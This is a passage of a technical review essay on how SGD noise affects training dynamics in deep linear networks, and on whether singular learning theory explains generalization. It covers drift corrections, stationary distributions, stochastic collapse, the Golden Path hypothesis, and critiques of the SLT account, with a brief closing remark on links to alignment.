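Without label noise, the drift is 2β(s − w)²w, but the formula in the 2026 paper gives 2β(s − w). *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) analyzes the same small network, and its equation agrees with the direct calculation after adjusting for a loss that is twice as large. The 2026 paper also gives two expressions for the label noise part of the drift, 2βσ and βσ for depth 2. Both omit the factor w and the square on σ.

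The difference matters most on the plateaus. With clean labels, s = 1, w = 0.001 and β = 0.005, the gradient drift is 0.002. The paper's formula adds an Itô drift of 0.01, five times as large, so mainly noise would move the network off the saddle. The direct calculation gives an Itô drift of only 0.00001, and never more than half a percent of the gradient drift at this temperature. The paper concludes that SGD noise leaves the saddle-to-saddle pattern basically intact, and the corrected formula therefore supports that conclusion better than the printed one does.

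With several modes, the same calculation at depth 2 adds a term β(s − w)·Σw′(s′ − w′), summed over the other modes. The modes therefore influence each other slightly through the noise, even when the weights are balanced and aligned, so the separate equations are an approximation. Without label noise, every version of the Itô drift vanishes at w = s, so the paper's result about where training ends doesn't depend on which version is right.

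### How well the assumptions hold

Noise also pushes the network away from alignment, because the matrix xxᵀ for a random input has nonzero off-diagonal entries, which push the network to mix modes. Corlouer and colleagues measured this mixing during SGD and found that it was small for most of training at depths 2 and 4. A few mixed amplitudes rose while the network was learning a mode, and the one between the two strongest modes rose the most.

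SGD noise does restore balance between the layers. In the network with one weight per layer, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant. Ziyin and colleagues prove that SGD noise shrinks this difference, at a rate of β(2(s − w)² + σ²) in the notation used here. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to linear networks of any depth and width and finds a preferred end state in which the layers are balanced and aligned.

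At low temperature the difference shrinks slowly. With β = 0.005, s = 1 and clean labels, it shrinks by at most 1% per unit of time, and it stops shrinking as w approaches s. This is consistent with what Corlouer and colleagues saw. When they started from unbalanced weights, the imbalance hardly changed in absolute terms and shrank relative to the weights mainly because the weights grew. Weights that started balanced stayed approximately balanced. Their diffusion formula worked reasonably well in both cases, so it doesn't seem to need exact balance.

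### Where the modes settle

With clean labels, the gradient drift and the size of the noise near w = s are both proportional to the remaining error. The noise fades as the error shrinks, as it does along the sticky degenerate directions in the 2024 post, and w settles at exactly s. The paper's stationary distribution for each mode is therefore a point mass at the teacher's value, which is also where gradient descent without noise ends up.

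With label noise, the kicks continue at w = s and have nearly constant strength close to it. The amplitude then fluctuates around s with an approximately Gaussian distribution, which is a Boltzmann distribution for a quadratic loss. To leading order its variance is

(βL/2)·σ²·s^(2(L−1)/L)

For the strongest mode, with β = 0.005 and a label noise variance of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.022 at depth 2 and 0.032 at depth 4. Corlouer and colleagues place the average slightly above s. A direct calculation at depth 2 gives an average slightly below s, but the shift is under 0.001 at these settings.

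Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, support the constant-noise approximation. They estimate that, at the end of training a single-layer network with label noise, the noise's dependence on the weights matters only at high temperatures. They also show that SGD on a finite dataset can violate detailed balance, meaning that probability keeps circulating in the steady state. Corlouer and colleagues assume detailed balance, which is much safer for one mode at a time than for many interacting weights.

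Bayesian estimation of w directly from n data points, with a flat prior, gives a posterior variance of σ²/n. At depth 2, this matches the SGD variance when n = 1/(βs). For β = 0.005, that is 200 data points for the strongest mode, 286 for the middle one and 500 for the weakest. So no single posterior temperature fits all the modes, even where SGD looks like a Boltzmann distribution in each mode separately.

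Corlouer and colleagues checked the end points by plotting the strongest mode's amplitude over many runs. With clean labels, the amplitudes ended up sharply concentrated at 1.0, as predicted. With a label noise variance of 0.1, their distribution was approximately Gaussian. The researchers suspect that SGD would still converge to a single point in the long run. But their formula gives a positive D at w = s, so the fluctuations should continue if the learning rate is constant and the noisy labels are fresh.

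They also simulated the Langevin equation for clean labels, both with SGD's own noise covariance and with isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction and at every point. Isotropic noise gave the widest distribution. Under balanced weights, the variance of its effect on w is proportional to w^(2(L−1)/L). This variance grows until the network has learned the mode and doesn't vanish afterwards, so isotropic noise produces neither a peak nor a point mass. Ziyin and colleagues add that isotropic noise makes a² − b² drift without limit, whereas SGD noise brings it to zero.

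The simulation with SGD's own covariance came closer to SGD, but its end points were still more spread out than the predicted point mass. Corlouer and colleagues attribute this to the finite time step, and smaller steps did reduce the spread. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the covariance is zero at a perfect fit at any time step. Stopping the runs before they had converged might also leave some spread.

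The existence of a stationary distribution doesn't guarantee that SGD reaches it. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) prove that SGD with shrinking steps converges to critical points in deep linear networks if the loss includes a penalty on large weights. They describe the question as open for the plain squared loss, which Corlouer and colleagues use.

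There is also a second possible end point. If all the weights are zero, both the gradient and the noise vanish, so a point mass at w = 0 is stationary too. Ziyin and colleagues show that, in a two-layer network, SGD ends up there when the temperature is too high. In the units of the 2026 paper, the threshold is

β = 2s / (2s² + σ²)

Above the threshold temperature, SGD noise shrinks w faster than the gradient can increase it. For the strongest mode with clean labels, the threshold is 1, which is 200 times the temperature in the experiments and too high for the continuous-time equation to be reliable. Weak modes with noisy labels have much lower thresholds. A mode of strength 0.01 with a label noise variance of 1 has a threshold of about 0.02, four times the experimental temperature. Noise at that level would stop the network from learning the mode, but none of the experiments in the 2026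 paper test modes that weak.

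## Do these results explain why neural networks generalize?

Singular learning theory suggests the following explanation of why networks trained with SGD generalize:

1. Among minima with the same loss, the more degenerate ones have lower Bayesian generalization error.
2. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the most degenerate minima.
3. SGD ends up where the posterior does.
4. So SGD finds networks that generalize.

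Watanabe proved the first two claims for Bayesian learners with large samples. Corlouer tests whether SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates. So far, some of the toy runs have ended up where the free energy predicts, and others have got stuck. He hasn't tested the conclusion.

Even a perfect match between SGD and the posterior wouldn't quite explain why neural networks generalize, because the λ/n result covers only predictions averaged over the posterior. For an ordinary model with one parameter, a single draw from the posterior has an expected excess error of about 1/n, twice that of the averaged prediction. The draw does worse because it typically lands about one posterior width from the best fit to the sample, which is itself off from the true parameter by about the same amount.

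### Different weights, same function

In the landscapes of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, every minimum computes the same function, which limits what they can show about generalization. The loss is Q(w)², so Q is zero at every minimum, whether in the steep well, in the flat well or on a valley floor, and the model predicts zero for every input. A run that gets stuck at a less degenerate minimum therefore has the same test error as one that reaches the most degenerate minimum.

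The experiments with deep linear networks have a similar limitation. Corlouer and colleagues draw fresh batches from the target distribution at every step, so there is no gap between training loss and test loss to explain. With clean labels, the loss is half the squared distance between the network's matrix W and the teacher M. It is zero only when W = M, so all runs that reach zero loss, with or without noise, have learned the same function.

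A finite dataset would change this. With 10 clean examples in 12 dimensions, infinitely many matrices fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs for new inputs. An appendix to the 2026 paper sketches the finite case: when SGD samples a batch of b from N examples without replacement, the noise covariance shrinks by a factor of (N − b)/(N − 1). At the default batch size of 1, that factor is 1, so the noise doesn't shrink. The important difference is that with few examples, the training loss no longer determines the function, and the noise could influence which one the network learns.

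Corlouer's view has become more cautious. The 2024 post said that flat minima tend to generalize better, and suggested from the relation between noise and curvature that noise, degeneracy and generalization may be connected. In 2026, he and his coauthors write that the noise "might in itself not matter for learning a particular feature", because gradient descent without noise learns the same features in the same order. The peak in diffusion would then be a sign that the network is learning a feature, without helping it to learn. The two views are compatible, since noise can change which weights a training run reaches without changing what the network computes.

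### The Golden Path hypothesis

Corlouer and colleagues name the Golden Path hypothesis as a direction for future work. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for online learning, in which a network sees each example only once. The hypothesis is that SGD is a noisy version of gradient descent and follows roughly the same path. If the noise drops partway through training, the loss should soon follow the curve of a run that had little noise from the start, and the two networks should compute similar functions.

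The 2026 paper paraphrases this both as a claim that gradient descent never has a higher loss than SGD from the same starting point and as a claim that noise doesn't affect which function the network learns. The original version is more testable because it predicts what happens when the noise changes.

Vyas and colleagues trained two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They varied the batch size and compared runs after equal numbers of steps. With fresh data, which they only imitated for one classifier by making ten passes over randomly altered images, larger batches consistently gave a lower loss. With small datasets that the networks saw repeatedly, larger batches did better at first, but the noisier, smaller-batch runs eventually reached a lower test loss.

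They then trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps before switching to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply and then followed the low-noise curve, shifted in time. They also compared the networks' output probabilities. After the switch, these differed between a formerly noisy network and a low-noise network with the same loss about as much as they did between two low-noise networks with different random starts.

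This is good evidence that noise doesn't lead online training to a very different kind of function. It is weaker evidence that the functions are the same, because networks with different random starts also give different outputs. The low-noise runs used batches of 512, so they only approximate gradient descent on the whole distribution.

In the 2024 post's parabolic valley, SGD drifts along the floor and gradient descent doesn't, yet both compute the same function. This illustrates why Vyas and colleagues shouldn't claim, and don't, that the weights follow the same path under both methods. They prove that SGD follows exactly the gradient descent path on average in a quadratic bowl with equal noise everywhere, but the valley isn't a quadratic bowl, and its noise produces a net drift.

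The deep linear networks behave as the hypothesis predicts, but they are an easy case because only one function minimizes the loss. Corlouer and colleagues want to extend the analysis to nonlinear networks, starting with two-layer ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero when their input is negative. If the hypothesis holds there, theorists could often ignore the noise and study gradient descent alone.

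### Stochastic collapse

There is also evidence that noise matters. Chen and colleagues, whose work helps to explain the stuck runs, found that sets SGD cannot leave are very common in neural networks. If all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, then every example gives those weights a zero gradient and the neuron stays dead. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. Either way, the network behaves like a smaller one. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 such sets for dead neurons and 9,900 for identical pairs.

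SGD noise can pull a network into these sets, which Chen and colleagues call stochastic collapse. In one dimension, with the set at zero, it attracts SGD if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D is the strength of the noise. D″(0) can't be negative, so enough noise can hold SGD at a point where the loss curves downward. The network then stays simple even though it could lower its training loss by leaving.

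Chen and colleagues found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, so collapse isn't confined to toy models. But their demonstration that collapse improves generalization is limited to a linear student network learning from a linear teacher.

In deep linear networks, the points where a mode's amplitude and weights are zero form a set of this kind, and strong enough noise keeps weak modes there. With a finite dataset, errors in the labels can create weak modes that aren't in the teacher. Suppressing those would help the network generalize, but the same noise could also suppress weak but real features.

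Corlouer and colleagues cite further evidence on this side, including a 2021 result that noise leads diagonal linear networks to sparser solutions than gradient descent finds. But it may be possible to get the same benefits without noise. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Geiping and coauthors in which gradient descent on the full dataset matched SGD once the loss included a penalty on large gradients.

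Much of the apparent conflict with the Golden Path comes from differences in the training data. Vyas and colleagues also found that noise helps when a network sees the same examples repeatedly, and they limit their hypothesis to fresh data. Some tension remains because dead and identical neurons can trap SGD on fresh data too, yet they found no advantage from noise in their experiments on fresh data.

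### Attempts to repair the Bayesian comparison

Some recent work still treats SGD as a posterior sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. It derives a posterior from SGD by assuming that the noise covariance varies slowly with the parameters and then replacing it with a constant. Corlouer's results show that this approximation can fail badly near degenerate minima, where the noise can shrink to zero.

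Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to account for the degeneracy. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time t. In their theory, the weights late in training move a distance proportional to

t^(d_s/(2λ))

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the parameters it can reach. One small language model had an exponent of 0.49, close to ordinary diffusion, while an image classifier called ResNet18 had 0.004 and hardly moved. These fits support a power law, but they say less about λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s from the same measured exponent. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ amounts to saying that the exponent is at most 1/2.

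From this they derive a local steady state proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is a constant and

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Here ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages, and D acts as a temperature that depends on the local degeneracy. They tested the idea by training many copies of a small network on a toy dataset. SGD favored one cluster of solutions more than an approximate posterior did, but the two distributions nearly matched after the correction.

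But they chose ξ by checking how well the theory reproduced SGD's distribution, so the agreement is less impressive than a prediction without adjustable parameters. At the value they used, 0.5, the formula makes regions that are more degenerate colder if d_s is fixed, which fits the stickiness that Corlouer and Macé found. The derivation, however, applies within a region where λ is roughly constant, so it doesn't determine how runs divide between two separate wells, which is where SGD departed most clearly from the posterior in 2024.

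In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) define free energy as F = U − TS, where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. They trained image classifiers at many fixed learning rates, estimated U and S for each, and looked for a temperature T at which the observed U and S gave the lowest F. For a network too small to memorize its data, T rose smoothly with the learning rate. A larger network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low ones T fell toward zero during training.

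This matches what Corlouer and colleagues found for single modes with and without label noise. But the test is weaker than the word "minimization" suggests, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared each distribution only with those from other learning rates and calculated T from the same data. Any set of runs in which U and S rise together, with U rising faster and faster, would pass. They also studied training loss, so they didn't test whether lower free energy means better generalization.

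*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect training with the learning coefficient. Larsson assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and studies how a run moves among zero-loss parameters when the learning rate is very small. In the candidate limit, the run moves from less degenerate regions to more degenerate ones and ends in the most degenerate region it can reach without leaving zero loss.

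SGD got stuck in the quartic valley of the 2024 post, but Larsson's calculation gives the opposite result there for noise that is equal in all directions. Because the valley widens toward the origin, the process feels an average pull toward the origin of 1/w₂ at distance w₂. This is just strong enough that the process eventually reaches the origin and stays there. The method doesn't cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which Larsson names as a case of particular interest and which Corlouer and Macé derived at the minima of their models. The paper also doesn't prove that the full process converges to the candidate limit.

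These theories leave open several of the problems that Corlouer has named. Larsson, Hennick and De Baerdemacker all assume Gaussian noise, whereas Corlouer's lists of problems from 2024 and 2026 both include heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme batches are much more common. The theories also use continuous time, which leaves out the finite steps that carried SGD over the barrier in the double well. Corlouer and colleagues suggest handling large steps with "central flows", equations for the average path of an oscillating optimizer. The experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues include finite steps, but without a theory of what the steps contribute.

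There has been more progress on realistic landscapes, through measurements like those of Hennick and De Baerdemacker in language and image models. For deep linear networks, Nguegnang and colleagues proved a convergence theorem without assuming that inputs have identity covariance, as Corlouer and colleagues must for their separate equations. The theorem doesn't describe how modes interact during training, which is another problem on Corlouer's list.

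### Objections to the SLT account

Even if SGD did sample from the posterior, it would still be unclear how much SLT adds, since researchers had evidence of a bias toward simple solutions before SLT became a common tool for studying deep networks. In 2020, Mingard and coauthors reported experiments relating SGD to Bayesian sampling, and in 2023 Chen and colleagues listed more than a dozen works on why training favors sparse or low-rank networks.

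Chen and colleagues point out that much of that earlier work covers only particular architectures or reports observations without giving a mechanism. In SLT's favor, the learning coefficient has one definition for a very wide range of models and a proven relation to Bayesian error.

But a function with a low learning coefficient isn't necessarily simple in the everyday sense. For example, suppose a model predicts y = Q(w)·x with Q(w) = 3 + (w − 1)⁵. If the true slope is 3, the loss near the best parameter is proportional to (w − 1)¹⁰, so λ is 1/10. If the true slope is 0, λ is 1/2 and the Bayesian error is five times as large. A slope of 3 is no simpler than a slope of 0, and the model learns it more easily only because of how Q is built. We can use SLT to predict how well a model will generalize given the truth and the parameterization. To explain why neural networks generalize, we also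 need to know why their most degenerate solutions tend to suit real data.

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that SLT is exact for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. But he argues that large networks may need an unrealistic amount of data to approach this limit, in the worst case an amount exponential in the number of parameters. SLT also requires exact degeneracy, which a tiny error in how the network represents the truth can remove.

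One of Vaintrob's examples is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. In a mean-field analysis, which treats each neuron as an independent draw from a shared distribution, a great many different draws give approximately correct outputs because the neurons' errors average out. The main term in the free energy comes from an integral over that distribution, so no single basin determines that term. The resulting coefficient is irrational, but λ must be rational.

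Approximate degeneracy can still be useful. The loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2 in the limit of infinite data, because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. Below about a million samples, however, the quartic term dominates and the posterior behaves much as if λ were 1/4. At realistic sample sizes, 1/4 therefore predicts the posterior's behavior better than the exact value of 1/2.

This works because the small term and the large term are clearly separated, and Vaintrob doubts that they are in real networks. The second example is factoring a weight matrix into two smaller ones. SLT has a special prediction for when some singular values are exactly zero, but in trained networks most of them fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

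The same concern applies to the teacher in Corlouer's 2026 experiments, which has three clear features and nine exact zeros. With α = 0.4, twelve modes would decrease gradually from 1.0, 0.76 and 0.64 to 0.37, with no obvious cutoff between features and zeros. The equations for individual modes would still apply, but the plateaus between them would be much harder to see.

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about the experiments SLT has inspired, including work by Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory to neural networks. On this view, quantities like an estimated λ are useful thermodynamic measurements whether or not a singularity explains them. Timaeus has related one such quantity to attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. This work addresses another item on Corlouer's 2024 list, the link between degeneracy and the circuits inside networks.

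### The link to alignment

Corlouer and colleagues briefly suggest that this research bears on AI safety because understanding the biases of training may be important for alignment. They cite Lehalleur and coauthors (2025), who argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network's structure and generalization. Two networks can behave identically on the training data but differently in a new situation, and the biases of training affect which one a developer gets. Fresh training data doesn't remove this problem if the network later receives kinds of input that were absent from training.

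In an online comment, Corlouer argues for using physics to study neural networks because it has been productive in neuroscience. Corlouer adds that progress on AI might in principle be easier, since researchers can read and change all of a network's weights.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a coauthor of both the 2026 paper and *You Are What You Eat*, has taken the bolder view that the free-energy trade-off between fit and simplicity affects whether training produces an aligned system. Corlouer doesn't make that argument in his two works on SGD, and it would require SGD to match the posterior much more closely than it did in those works.
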